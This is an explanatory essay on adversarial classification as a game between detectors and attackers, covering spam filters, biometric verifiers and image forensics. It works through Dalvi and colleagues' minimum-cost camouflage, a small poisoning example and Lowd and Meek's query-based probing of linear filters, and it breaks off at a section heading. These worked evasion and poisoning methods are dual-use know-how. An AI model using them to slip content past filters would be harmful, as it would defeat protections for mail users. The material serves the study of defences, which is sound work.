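# Adversarial classification as a game: spam filtering, biometric verification and multimedia forensics

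## Detection when someone is trying to be missed

Adversarial classification is the study of yes-or-no detection problems in which someone shapes the inputs to get a wrong answer. Spammers write their messages to get past spam filters. An impostor presents a face or a fingerprint to a biometric verifier, which compares it with the record of the person the impostor claims to be. A forger edits a photograph and tries to remove the traces that a forensic test would detect. Researchers in all three fields now model the problem as a game between a defender, who chooses the decision rule, and an attacker, who chooses or alters the inputs.

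### Two errors and a threshold

If nobody is trying to evade the detector, detection is an ordinary statistical problem. The defender sees an input and decides between the null hypothesis, H0, that it is innocent or genuine, and the alternative, H1, that it comes from the attacker's side. Flagging an innocent input is a false alarm, and letting through one of the attacker's is a miss. Most detectors reduce the input to a single score and flag it if the score is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

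Take a toy filter that counts how many of three suspicious words a message contains, with these invented frequencies:

| Suspicious words in the message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent mail | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Spam | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

If the filter flags messages with two or more of the words, it raises a false alarm on 3% of innocent mail and misses 30% of spam. Flagging only messages with all three words cuts false alarms to 1% but doubles misses to 60%. Flagging messages with at least one of the words makes both error rates 10%.

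Which threshold is best depends on what the errors cost, and those costs are often hard to state. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson offered a way round this in 1933: cap the false alarm probability at some level α, then choose, among all the rules that respect the cap, the one with the fewest misses. They also proved what that rule looks like. It flags an input x when the likelihood ratio

P(x | H1) / P(x | H0)

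exceeds a cutoff, and α fixes the cutoff. In the toy filter the ratio is 0.11 for messages with none of the words, then 2.9, 15 and 40 for one, two and three. So the defender starts flagging at the right-hand end of the table and stops when the allowance runs out. With a cap of 4%, that means a threshold of two words. (One percentage point of allowance is left over. The exact optimum spends it by flagging one-word messages at random, one in seven; a plain threshold forgoes it.)

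### When the inputs depend on the detector

The Neyman-Pearson argument assumes both rows of the table are fixed, but a spammer who knows the threshold can change the second row. If the spammer can remove one suspicious word from each message and still sell the product, the two-word messages fall below the threshold and misses rise from 30% to 60%. If the spammer can remove two, all the spam gets through. The false alarm rate stays at 3% in both cases.

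Retraining the filter on the new spam doesn't fix it. With two deletions allowed, 90% of spam now contains exactly one suspicious word and 10% contains none. Suppose the defender responds by giving up the 4% cap and flagging every message with at least one of the words. The defender expects 10% false alarms and 10% misses. But the spammer adapts again, deleting every suspicious word from messages that began with one or two. The filter then catches only spam that began with three, and misses the other 60%. The expected miss rate was too low because it was based on spam altered to evade the old filter.

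*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) starts from the premise that nearly all data mining algorithms assume the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does, and that this assumption is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection.

An attacker is also worse than bad luck of the same size. Barni (2012), in *Adversary-aware signal processing*, a keynote talk, has an example that amounts to telling two coins apart, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 50%. Random noise that flips a fifth of the results moves the first coin to 74% and leaves the second at 50%, and enough tosses will still separate them. An attacker who may alter a fifth of the results from either coin chooses which ones to alter, and brings both to 70%. No number of tosses helps after that. Barni's word for surviving noise is robustness, and for surviving a rational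 attacker, security. (An attacker who could touch only the fair coin would have to alter 40% of its results to get the same effect, so it matters a good deal which inputs the attacker can reach.)

Concept drift is change in the data a deployed model receives, and machine learning has methods for detecting it and retraining the model. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) notes that most definitions of drift cover any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and proposes sorting drift by its cause. In spam filtering the cause is the main difficulty, because spammers adapt their messages to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues objected that learners that track drift let the data-generating process change over time but don't let that change depend on the classifier.

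Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call the two cases intrinsic drift, which has sources outside the model, and performative drift, in which the next batch of data depends on the model now deployed. Standard drift detectors cannot distinguish them, so the paper proposes an experiment on the live stream. For a while, an arbitrary checkerboard pattern replaces the model in labelling incoming items. The labels swap after a fixed number of items, and a statistical test checks whether the density of inputs has changed in step with them. On simulated streams with no performative drift, the test falsely detected it in 0% to 20% of runs. A mail provider would have to misfile mail deliberately to run such a test, and presumably few would bother, since nobody doubts that spammers react to filters.

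### The parts of a game

If the inputs depend on the decision rule, the defender needs some model of how. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) defines a two-player game by each player's set of strategies and the payoff each receives for every pair of strategies. In a detection game, the defender's strategies are decision rules, often only those that respect a cap on false alarms. The attacker's strategies are ways of altering inputs, often within a distortion limit, the largest change allowed. The modeller must also specify what each player knows and who moves first before the game can be solved.

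Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe how spammers misspelled incriminating words and added harmless ones to get past text filters, then in 2005 began putting the whole message inside an attached image. Filter makers responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and filter makers turned to classifiers trained on visual features.

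Cut that down to two strategies a side. Suppose the false alarm cap leaves room for only one strict check, on text or on images, and that the share of spam the filter misses is as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| | Spammer sends text | Spammer sends images |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks text | 10% | 50% |
| Defender checks images | 40% | 20% |

The spammer wants a high number and the defender wants a low one. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

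A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best result, given what the other player does. If the defender uses the text check, the spammer's best response is to send images. The defender's best response is then to switch to the image check, the spammer's is to switch back to text, and the defender's is to return to the text check. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, so none of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium.

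There is an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among strategies at random with chosen probabilities. If the defender checks text one time in three and images two times in three, text spam gets through with probability ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 40% = 30%, and image spam with probability ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%, so the spammer has no reason to prefer either type. If the spammer sends half of each, both checks miss 30% of the spam, so the defender has no reason to prefer either check. This pair of mixed strategies is the Nash equilibrium.

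The result depends on who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the move. A defender who must announce one fixed check does best with the image check, but the spammer then sends text and 40% gets through. If the spammer must commit first, images are the better choice, and only 20% gets through. Moving first hurts in this game because it reveals the choice. If the defender announces the one-in-three lottery but keeps each draw secret, the share that gets through returns to 30%.

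A defender who moves first therefore has to choose a detection rule with the attacker's response in mind, as Barni argued to an audience used to attacking fixed detectors. Plain retraining is instead a search for a model that is optimal on the data that results from its own use. Gower-Winter and colleagues repeat a known result that such a model can do no better, and may do worse, than the best model chosen by taking its effect on the data into account.

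If the image check missed only 5% of text spam instead of 40%, it would beat the text check whatever the spammer sent, making it a dominant strategy. The spammer's best reply would be to send images, 20% of which would get through, and neither side would need to randomise or guess. Tondi and colleagues warn that a Nash equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee that the players will end up playing it, so a dominant strategy is much more reliable. Barni and Tondi (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Binary Detection*, study a hypothesis-testing game in which the defender has a dominant strategy, at least for long sequences of data.

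Few real detection problems are entirely zero-sum. Rewriting messages takes the spammer effort, and blocking a legitimate business letter hurts the defender without helping the spammer.

### Spam, faces and forged pictures

The three applications fill in the game differently.

| Application | H0 | What the attacker wants | What limits the attacker's changes | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
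| Spam filtering | The message is legitimate mail | Spam in the inbox | The message must stay readable and still sell the product | The recipient loses a wanted message |
| Biometric verification | The sample comes from the person the user claims to be | Access under someone else's identity | The sample must match the victim's record and get past any check for fakes | The rightful user cannot get in |
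| Multimedia forensics | The image or recording is authentic | A forgery that passes as authentic | The result must look natural and keep the forged content | Genuine evidence loses its credit, or an innocent person comes under suspicion |

In biometric verification, admitting an impostor is a false acceptance, and turning away the rightful user is a false rejection. When H0 is "genuine user", refusing access is the alarm, so a false acceptance is a miss and a false rejection is a false alarm. Barni and Tondi use the same setup, with an attacker who tries to prevent the alarm, for instance to get an unauthorised person into a system. The labels are reversed if a match is treated as the positive result, which makes a false acceptance a false positive.

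The penalties in the last column vary widely, even within one application. Dalvi and colleagues called false alarms the dominant harm in spam filtering and, in their experiments, penalized the filter 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much for losing a legitimate message as for letting a spam message through.

The column on limits is harder to express mathematically. A distortion limit suits a forger, who starts from a particular picture and wants to keep most of it. It suits an impostor less well, because Barni noted that distortion is not an issue in a masquerade attack, where the attacker has no original to stay close to and wants any sample that the verifier accepts. A limit reappears when the impostor holds up a phone showing the victim's face, since the picture has to pass the check for fakes and still be good enough to match the victim.

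In all three rows, the attacker alters only inputs from the attacker's own side. This is the usual assumption, but it does not always fit forensics. Cameras leave a faint noise pattern, or fingerprint, in the pictures they take, and an attacker might replace one camera's fingerprint in an image with another's. This is one of the cases that led Tondi and colleagues to study attackers who act under both hypotheses. Barni and Tondi point out that in a court case, the attacker may want to cause a false alarm that accuses an innocent party.

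### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

In evasion, the attacker alters an input at decision time so that a fixed detector accepts it, for example by deleting words from a finished message. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the data the detector learns from.

In the toy filter, a few messages are enough to poison the threshold. Suppose the defender sets it at two suspicious words using 1,000 innocent messages, of which 30, or 3%, contain at least that many. This is within the 4% cap. The spammer then slips 11 extra messages into the innocent pile, each with two suspicious words. The count becomes 41 out of 1,011, just over 4%, so the defender has to raise the threshold to three words. Misses double from 30% to 60% without the spammer altering any advertisements, and the false alarm rate on real innocent mail falls from 3% to 1%. Poisoning generally changes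 both error rates, whereas evasion by an attacker who works only on H1 inputs doesn't change the false alarm rate of a fixed rule.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Many of the evasion attacks it cites from outside the laboratory are crude. In the second half of 2020, for example, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, and images or videos of other people.

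Attackers also differ in what they know. Biggio and Roli divide knowledge of a detector into four parts: the training data, the features it measures, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four and, if the detector stays fixed, is the second mover in a Stackelberg game. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked instead how much an attacker could learn about a filter from outside. Defenders still test against attackers with perfect knowledge because this shows the worst case.

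An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, collects similar data, trains a substitute detector and attacks the substitute, hoping the attack will also work on the real one. Attackers with the least knowledge, called zero-knowledge or black-box attackers, can only submit inputs and see the detector's outputs. Biggio and Roli reasonably think "zero-knowledge" is an exaggeration. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and must have some idea of what kind of features it uses, or none of their changes to the input would have any effect.

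### Two research lines, one game

Researchers developed the game framing twice. In data mining it dates from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs; Lowd and Meek followed a year later. Biggio and Roli treat these papers as the beginning of adversarial machine learning, contrary to the common belief that it began in 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. Biggio and Roli also mention an older candidate, fake fingerprints moulded from plastic-like materials, and NIST goes back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

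Signal processing researchers came to the problem through copyright. *Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023) describes how worries about piracy in the late 1990s led engineers to hide watermarks in music and films. The engineers then learned that a public watermark detector helps pirates, who can keep querying it while they work on removing the mark. Researchers in a neighbouring area were treating the search for hidden messages in images as a hypothesis test. The community got its own journal in 2006 and its own workshop in 2009.

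At the 2012 workshop, Barni complained that researchers in all these fields face similar problems, hardly talk to one another, and keep reinventing the same solutions. Deciding whether a picture came from a particular camera, whether an e-mail is spam, or whether an iris belongs to a particular person is in each case a binary decision with an opponent. Barni admitted being surprised that a field called adversarial machine learning had existed since about 2004. In *Coping with the enemy*, Barni and Perez Gonzalez (2013) offered what they called a first attempt at a unified framework, covering media forensics, watermarking, adversarial machine learning and fake biometrics. It used game theory to model a defender who expects a rational attacker. Pérez González (2016), in *Adversarial Signal Processing*, still told audiences that engineers had built most signal-processing applications with honest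 users in mind.

Ideas also moved from machine learning into signal processing. *Adversarial Biometric Recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015), published in a signal-processing magazine, applied the machine-learning account of attacks to biometric systems. The two lines of research still frame the problem differently. Dalvi and colleagues assign a penalty to each feature the spammer changes and compute the disguise with the lowest total penalty against a particular learned filter. Barni and Tondi set a hard limit on the total change and ask whether both error rates can still fall to zero as the observed sequence grows.

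## One round between a spammer and a spam filter

In the model that Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004, changing feature i of a message from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs the spammer Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and the costs of separate changes add up to a total, W(x, x′). The spammer receives utility U_A(−, +) from a spam message that gets through and U_A(+, +) from one that the filter catches. The first sign is the filter's classification, the second is the true class, and plus means spam. The spammer cannot alter innocent mail and gets no utility from it.

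The defender has four utilities of the same kind: U_C(+, +) and U_C(−, −) for correct verdicts, and U_C(−, +) for a miss and U_C(+, −) for a false alarm, which are both normally negative. Measuring feature i may also reduce the defender's utility by Vᵢ. In counter-terrorism, measuring a feature can take a lot of staff and expensive equipment, but reading the words of an e-mail takes almost no resources, so the spam experiments did not test this part of the model.

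Write A(x) for what the spammer turns message x into, C for the filter's verdict and y for the true class. Each player maximises an average over all the mail:

Spammer: average of U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

Defender: average of U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features measured

Dalvi and colleagues followed the players through one round rather than trying to solve the game for a Nash equilibrium. The defender first trains a filter on untampered mail, as if there were no spammer. The spammer then works out the best disguise against that filter. Finally, the defender builds a second filter, the best one possible if the spammer uses that disguise. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) call this scheme, in which each player responds only to the other's last move, "forward myopic".

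### A filter that adds up word scores

The first filter is naive Bayes, which Dalvi and colleagues describe as the de facto standard for spam at the time. It is "naive" because it treats the words of a message as independent of one another once the class is known. The probability of a whole message is then a product of word probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(spam | x) / P(innocent | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(innocent)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | innocent)]

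Each term in the sum is the log-odds of one feature. It is positive for a word more common in spam and negative for a word more common in innocent mail. Training consists of counting the words in each set of mail.

The filter flags a message if the total exceeds a threshold, which follows from the defender's utilities:

log { [U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)] / [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)] }

In the experiments, a correct verdict scored 1 and a miss scored −1. If a false alarm scores −10, the fraction is 11/2, so the filter flags a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as innocent. If a false alarm scores −1,000, the message has to be about 500 times as likely to be spam. A message's gap is its total minus the threshold, and the filter flags the message if the gap is positive.

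Treating words as independent describes English poorly, but it helps the spammer. Each word shifts the total score by the same amount whatever else the message contains, so the spammer can work out the effect of any combination of changes by adding up their individual effects.

### The cheapest disguise

A spammer whose message has a positive gap needs a set of changes that closes the gap as cheaply as possible. Let δ be 1 for each change the spammer makes and 0 for each change the spammer doesn't make. The problem is then an integer program:

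minimise Σ W·δ, subject to Σ (drop in log-odds)·δ ≥ gap

with at most one new value for each feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage of the original. The spammer uses it only if it costs less than the gain from getting through, U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +). If the disguise costs more, the spammer sends the message as it is and the filter catches it.

In an invented case, spam and innocent mail are equally common and the log threshold is 0. A message x has log-odds of 2.5, so the filter labels it spam. The spammer can add up to three words, which cost 1 each and lower the log-odds by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Getting the message past the filter is worth 20. The two most effective words lower the log-odds by 2.4, which leaves the message above the threshold. All three lower them by 3.0, to −0.5, so the filter labels the message innocent. The spammer gains 20 at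 a cost of 3 by adding all three words, and therefore sends the altered message, x′.

If every word has the same cost, the spammer can add words in order of effect until the message passes. If costs differ, choosing words by their effect per unit of cost can make the total higher than necessary. Suppose the gap is 1.0, one word removes 0.9 of it at a cost of 1, and another removes all of it at a cost of 1.5. The first word removes more per unit of cost, but a spammer who starts with it must also add the second, for a total of 2.5, when the second alone would have been enough. Finding the set of words with the lowest total cost is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

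Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding the log-odds to whole steps. In steps of a tenth, the gap in the example is 25 and the words are worth 14, 10 and 6. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of removing w steps using only the first i words. The spammer either leaves out word i or adds it, so

F(i, w) = the smaller of F(i − 1, w) and F(i − 1, w − dropᵢ) + costᵢ

F is 0 when no steps remain to be removed, and infinite when steps remain but no words do. To find F(3, 25), the spammer first tries leaving out the third word. The other two words remove only 24 steps, so the cost is infinite. Adding the third word costs 1 and leaves 19 steps, which the spammer can remove only by adding both other words, at a cost of 2. The minimum cost is therefore 3, as before.

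This method is dynamic programming, and it saves work by solving each recurring sub-problem only once. With 50 candidate words there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of additions, but a gap of 25 steps gives at most 1,250 sub-problems. Finer steps give a more exact answer but make the calculation longer. The spammer can also rule out some messages in advance. If no word removes more than 1.4 per unit of cost, a budget of 20 removes at most 28, so a message more than 28 above the threshold can't be disguised within that budget.

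Up to this point the paper describes an evasion attack on a fixed filter, and NIST lists it among the earliest known.

### The filter's reply

The defender now rebuilds the filter, assuming that the spammer used exactly this strategy and that the original training mail had not been tampered with. The defender must also know how much effort each change takes the spammer and how much the spammer gains. The method also assumes that changing one word directly into another never takes more effort than going through a third word.

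Only one ingredient of naive Bayes needs replacing. The shares of spam and innocent mail are the same as before, and so is the probability of each innocent message. What has changed is the probability of seeing a given message x′ from a spammer, which becomes

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′

The possible originals of a message include the message itself if the spammer would send it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because disguising it isn't worthwhile. The probabilities in the sum still come from the naive Bayes model trained on mail that spammers haven't altered.

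In the example, suppose P(x | spam) = 0.004, P(x′ | spam) = 0.00061 and P(x′ | innocent) = 0.0010. The plain filter passes x′ because 0.00061 is less than 0.0010. The aware filter also counts the 0.004 that the spammer has moved from x to x′, which raises the spam probability of x′ to at least 0.00461. This is more than four times the innocent probability, so the aware filter flags x′.

The sum is "at least" 0.00461 because the spammer also turns messages other than x into x′. For example, a spam message that already contains the first of the three words lies 1.1 above the threshold and still needs both of the others, so it becomes x′ too. Six messages, including this one, differ from x only in already having one or two of the three words, and all six become x′. If the three words are equally common in spam, the full sum is about 0.0144.

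Finding all the originals is the hard part in practice, since the defender sees only x′ and would have to run the spammer's calculation on every message that might have led to it. Dalvi and colleagues proved two facts that narrow the search. First, the lowest-cost disguise contains no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must put the message back above the threshold, which rules out most words at once. Second, if the spammer turns x into x′ with a set of changes, a message that already has some of those changes also becomes x′, as in the example. The defender can therefore start by undoing one change at a time. If undoing a particular change does not give an original of x′, no larger combination that includes it will either.

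Adding up only the originals that are one change away gives a lower bound on the sum, and counting every combination of those changes gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is already enough to flag the message, or the upper bound is still too small, the defender needs no further search. In the experiments the lower bound worked well by itself. (The algorithm as printed has a slip that matters to anyone implementing it. In the line for the utility of flagging a message, U_C(−, +) stands where U_C(+, −) belongs.)

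### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the mail, testing on the remaining tenth, and rotating until every message had been used for testing. Getting a spam message through was worth 20 to the spammer in each of three scenarios.

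In the first scenario, the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each. This represents a spammer who must keep the sales pitch unchanged and pads it with up to 20 irrelevant words. In the second, added words cost 0.1 per character, as if the spammer paid for bandwidth, so the spammer can add about 200 characters. In the third, the spammer replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 per replacement. A spammer might do this to keep calling a product cheap without using the word "free". In the first two scenarios, the filter records only whether a word is present, while in the third it also counts how often the word occurs.

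These are the results with a false-alarm penalty of 10:

| What the spammer does | Plain filter: misses (of 481) | Plain filter: false alarms (of 2,412) | Aware filter: misses | Aware filter: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swaps synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

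Twenty added words are enough to get every spam message past the plain filter. The aware filter reduces the misses to 93, one fewer than the plain filter had before the attack. Replacing words with synonyms gives the spammer fewer options, since most words have only a few synonyms, and the plain filter still catches 73 spam messages. But the aware filter also reduces misses by less against this attack. It misses 164 spam messages, 70 more than the plain filter missed on unaltered mail.

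The counts convert to average utilities on a scale where a perfect filter scores 1. The plain filter scores 0.93 on unaltered mail and 0.66 once the spammer adds words, and the aware filter scores 0.94. Using no filter would score 0.67, so under attack the plain filter is slightly worse than no filter, because it stops no spam and still loses two legitimate messages.

Small changes to spam can cause this kind of damage. When Rios Insua and colleagues let a spammer add one innocent-looking word to messages in another collection, Spambase, the miss rate of naive Bayes rose from 19% to 50%.

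Ling-Spam is a rather easy test, though, because its legitimate mail all comes from people discussing linguistics, whose vocabulary has little in common with advertising. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) still uses it, as by far the smallest of four spam collections. Dalvi and colleagues also used a second public collection, Email-Data, with 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs. There the attack pushed the plain filter's average utility below zero, while the aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. Filters trained on Ling-Spam did only slightly worse on Email-Data than filters trained on Email-Data itself.

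### Why false alarms did not rise

In these tests, the aware filter lost less legitimate mail than the plain filter, even though it flags messages that the plain filter passes. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered. If the plain filter flags a certain message and disguising it is worthwhile for the spammer, the spammer will change any spam of that form before sending it. The sum for that form then contains no originals and equals zero, so the aware filter passes a legitimate message of the same form.

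New false alarms can arise just below the threshold, where the disguised spam ends up. Undoing any one change would put a disguised message back above the threshold, so only innocent messages within one change of the threshold are at risk. Presumably few postings to a linguistics list are that close.

The method does not guarantee this result. In the worked example, x makes up about 0.0003 of innocent mail (innocent mail of this form is e^2.5, or about 12, times rarer than spam of the same form). The aware filter stops flagging x and starts flagging x′, which makes up 0.0010 of innocent mail, so false alarms on these two forms roughly triple.

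The improvement on Ling-Spam also depends on very few messages. With a false-alarm penalty of 1,000, the plain filter loses one legitimate message out of 2,412, which is enough to lower its utility on unaltered mail to 0.54, below the 0.67 for having no filter. The aware filter loses none and scores 0.89 under attack. That one message accounts for most of the difference between the two filters' scores.

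Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence in *Adversarial classification*. They ran a similar test on Spambase's 4,601 messages, with a spammer who could add one word. Their aware filter had a clearly lower false alarm rate on attacked mail than naive Bayes had on the same mail before the attack. Its miss rate was also slightly lower than that of naive Bayes when the defender had a good idea of how likely the spammer thought a message was to be flagged. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they explain that disguising a message takes so little effort compared with the gain that hardly any spam arrives undisguised, which the defender can exploit.

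### A spammer who expects the reply

All of this depends on the spammer not anticipating the second filter. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that the spammer believes the defender is still using plain naive Bayes.

A spammer who knows about the aware filter can easily beat it by no longer disguising the mail. The filter assigns probability zero to spam of the form x, because it is built on the assumption that all such spam will arrive as x′, so it passes x. The spammer can then sell the product with the original text, without having to change three words.

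On Ling-Spam, the plain filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and none after the spammer added words, so the spammer could disguise all 387. The formula therefore implies that the aware filter would let all 387 through if the spammer sent them unaltered. Dalvi and colleagues report no test of the aware filter on unaltered spam.

The pair of strategies is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. If the spammer goes back to sending x, the defender's best response is the plain filter again, and the two players cycle like the spammer and filter maker who switched between text and images. The defender could flag both x and x′ and accept the extra false alarms. But flagging both is never the best response to a spammer who sends only one, so a defender who always best-responds to the spammer's last move will never try it.

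Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, object that the spammer responds to the initial filter, not the adaptive one. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each player can adapt only once. Both groups look for equilibria instead.

The other weak assumption is that both players know all of each other's gains and losses. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice, but think each side can usually make a rough guess. Spammers seldom have the filter's word scores either, which makes their half of the calculation harder. Naveiro and colleagues measured how a wrong guess affects the defender. They compared a filter that assumes one fixed value for the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught with a filter that averages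 over a range of values. If the spammer behaved as expected, the two did about equally well. As the spammer's estimates strayed from the assumed value, the fixed filter did worse, while the averaging filter kept an accuracy of at least 87%. However, averaging over too wide a range makes the filter less effective against a predictable spammer.

### Playing on

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds in the scenario where the spammer adds words. From the second round on, the spammer faces an aware filter, but the method for finding the smallest effective disguise works only against naive Bayes. After each round, the spammer therefore imitates the aware filter by training a new naive Bayes model on its classifications, then works out the next disguises against that model, starting each time from the original spam. The defender builds the next aware filter from the same model.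 The imitations performed almost as well as the filters they copied.

The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average utility kept alternating between two values.

The filter's utility goes up and down because the spammer alternates between two sets of words. Suppose "syntax" is one of the strongest signs of legitimate mail in the current model. The spammer adds it to the spam. The next model, trained on that mail, no longer counts "syntax" as a sign of legitimate mail, so the spammer drops it and adds other words. The latest spam then hardly contains "syntax", so the model after that counts it as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to it.

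Each model in this experiment learns only from the most recent round of mail. A defender who kept the mail from earlier rounds would find both sets of words in the spam, which should at least dampen the swings. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) describes a retraining scheme that, under certain conditions, is guaranteed to minimise an upper bound on the defender's risk from evasion.

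### What an equilibrium would take

Dalvi and colleagues proved one result about equilibria. Suppose that for any two messages, the spammer either can change the first into the second at a cost of 1 or cannot do it at all. At least one Nash equilibrium then exists, and the time it takes to compute one grows only polynomially as the number of possible messages increases. But fifty words that may be present or absent already allow about 10¹⁵ messages, and the calculation needs the exact probability of each one, which neither player will have.

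With more general costs, the main obstacle is the number of strategies. A filter assigns a verdict to every possible message. Ten words, each either present or absent, allow 1,024 messages and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ different filters, a number with 309 digits. The number of filters is doubly exponential in the number of words. The best algorithms known in 2004 for games that are not zero-sum could take time exponential in the number of strategies, so solving this game could take time triply exponential in the number of words.

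Later work has made a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium look less likely. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts Chen and Deng's proof that the problem is PPAD-complete for two-player games. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding one, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class.

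Dalvi and colleagues left open when equilibria exist in general and what they look like. If the number of possible messages is finite, so is the number of strategies, and Nash's theorem already guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. It remained open whether there is an equilibrium without randomising, and what happens when features vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel does. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) showed that a zero-sum game with continuous features has no equilibrium if neither player randomises and the attacker incurs even a small penalty for changes. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) showed that if both players may randomise, the zero-sum game always has approximate equilibria.

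Another reason Dalvi and colleagues settled for one round was that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent also plays optimally. They considered this "highly unrealistic" for spammers, and standard game theory doesn't cover how a defender should play against an opponent who plays suboptimally.

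## Probing a spam filter from outside, and filters in use today

A spammer who has never seen a filter's word scores can still test the filter by opening an account with a mail provider that uses it, sending messages to that account and checking which ones reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek based a theory of evasion on this kind of test in 2005. In their model, the spammer can submit any message to the filter but learns only whether the filter flags it. Learning theorists call each such test a membership query.

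### What the spammer is looking for

The spammer starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. There is also an ideal message, xᵃ, which would sell the product best, and every departure from it costs something:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name hurts the sales pitch more than removing most other words, so the name gets a larger aᵢ. This is a linear cost function, and it counts the changes if every aᵢ equals 1.

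The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes. The spammer wants to find a message whose cost is within a factor k of that minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description. Lowd and Meek named this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. "Reverse engineering" is slightly too strong a term, because the spammer needs only one low-cost message that passes and doesn't have to learn most of the filter.

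Some filters defeat any such search. Suppose a filter passes only two of all possible messages, and the spammer knows only the less useful one. Querying any message besides these two returns "flagged" and gives no hint of where the better one is, so the spammer can only guess.

### Finding the weights of a linear filter

Linear filters, like naive Bayes, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They are much easier to probe, and probing is simplest when the features vary continuously.

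An invented filter measures p, the percentage of letters in capitals, and e, the number of exclamation marks per 100 words. It flags a message if p + 4e is above 40. The spammer knows which features the filter measures but not the weight of 4 or the threshold of 40. The spammer's ideal message has p = 40 and e = 8, and the filter flags it. The spammer also has a dull message with p = 10 and e = 2, which passes.

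The spammer changes the ideal message into the dull one, one feature at a time. With p = 10 and e = 8, the filter still flags the message. With e = 2 the message passes, so exclamation marks must count towards the score. This step takes at most one query per feature.

The spammer then runs a binary search on e, holding p at 10. At each step, the spammer tests the midpoint between a flagged value and a passed one, and keeps the half in which the filter's decision changes. The search converges on e = 7.5, so the point e = 7.5, p = 10 lies on the filter's boundary.

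Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the spammer can treat the weight of an exclamation mark as 1. Lowering e by one unit, to 6.5, puts the message exactly one unit below the threshold. The spammer then raises p by four points before the filter flags the message again. Four points of capitals therefore add as much to the score as one exclamation mark, so the weight of p is ¼. With more features, the spammer would run the same line search along each.

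In the last step, the spammer compares weights with costs. If removing one exclamation mark per 100 words costs 1 and cutting capitals by one percentage point costs 0.2, each unit of cost lowers the score by 1.25 when spent on capitals and by 1 when spent on exclamation marks. The spammer therefore cuts capitals from 40% to 8%, at a cost of 6.4. Removing all the exclamation marks would also work, but would cost 8.

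Changing a single feature is enough because the score and the cost are both linear, so the same feature always gives the largest drop in score per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero, with polynomially many queries.

### Words that are either present or absent

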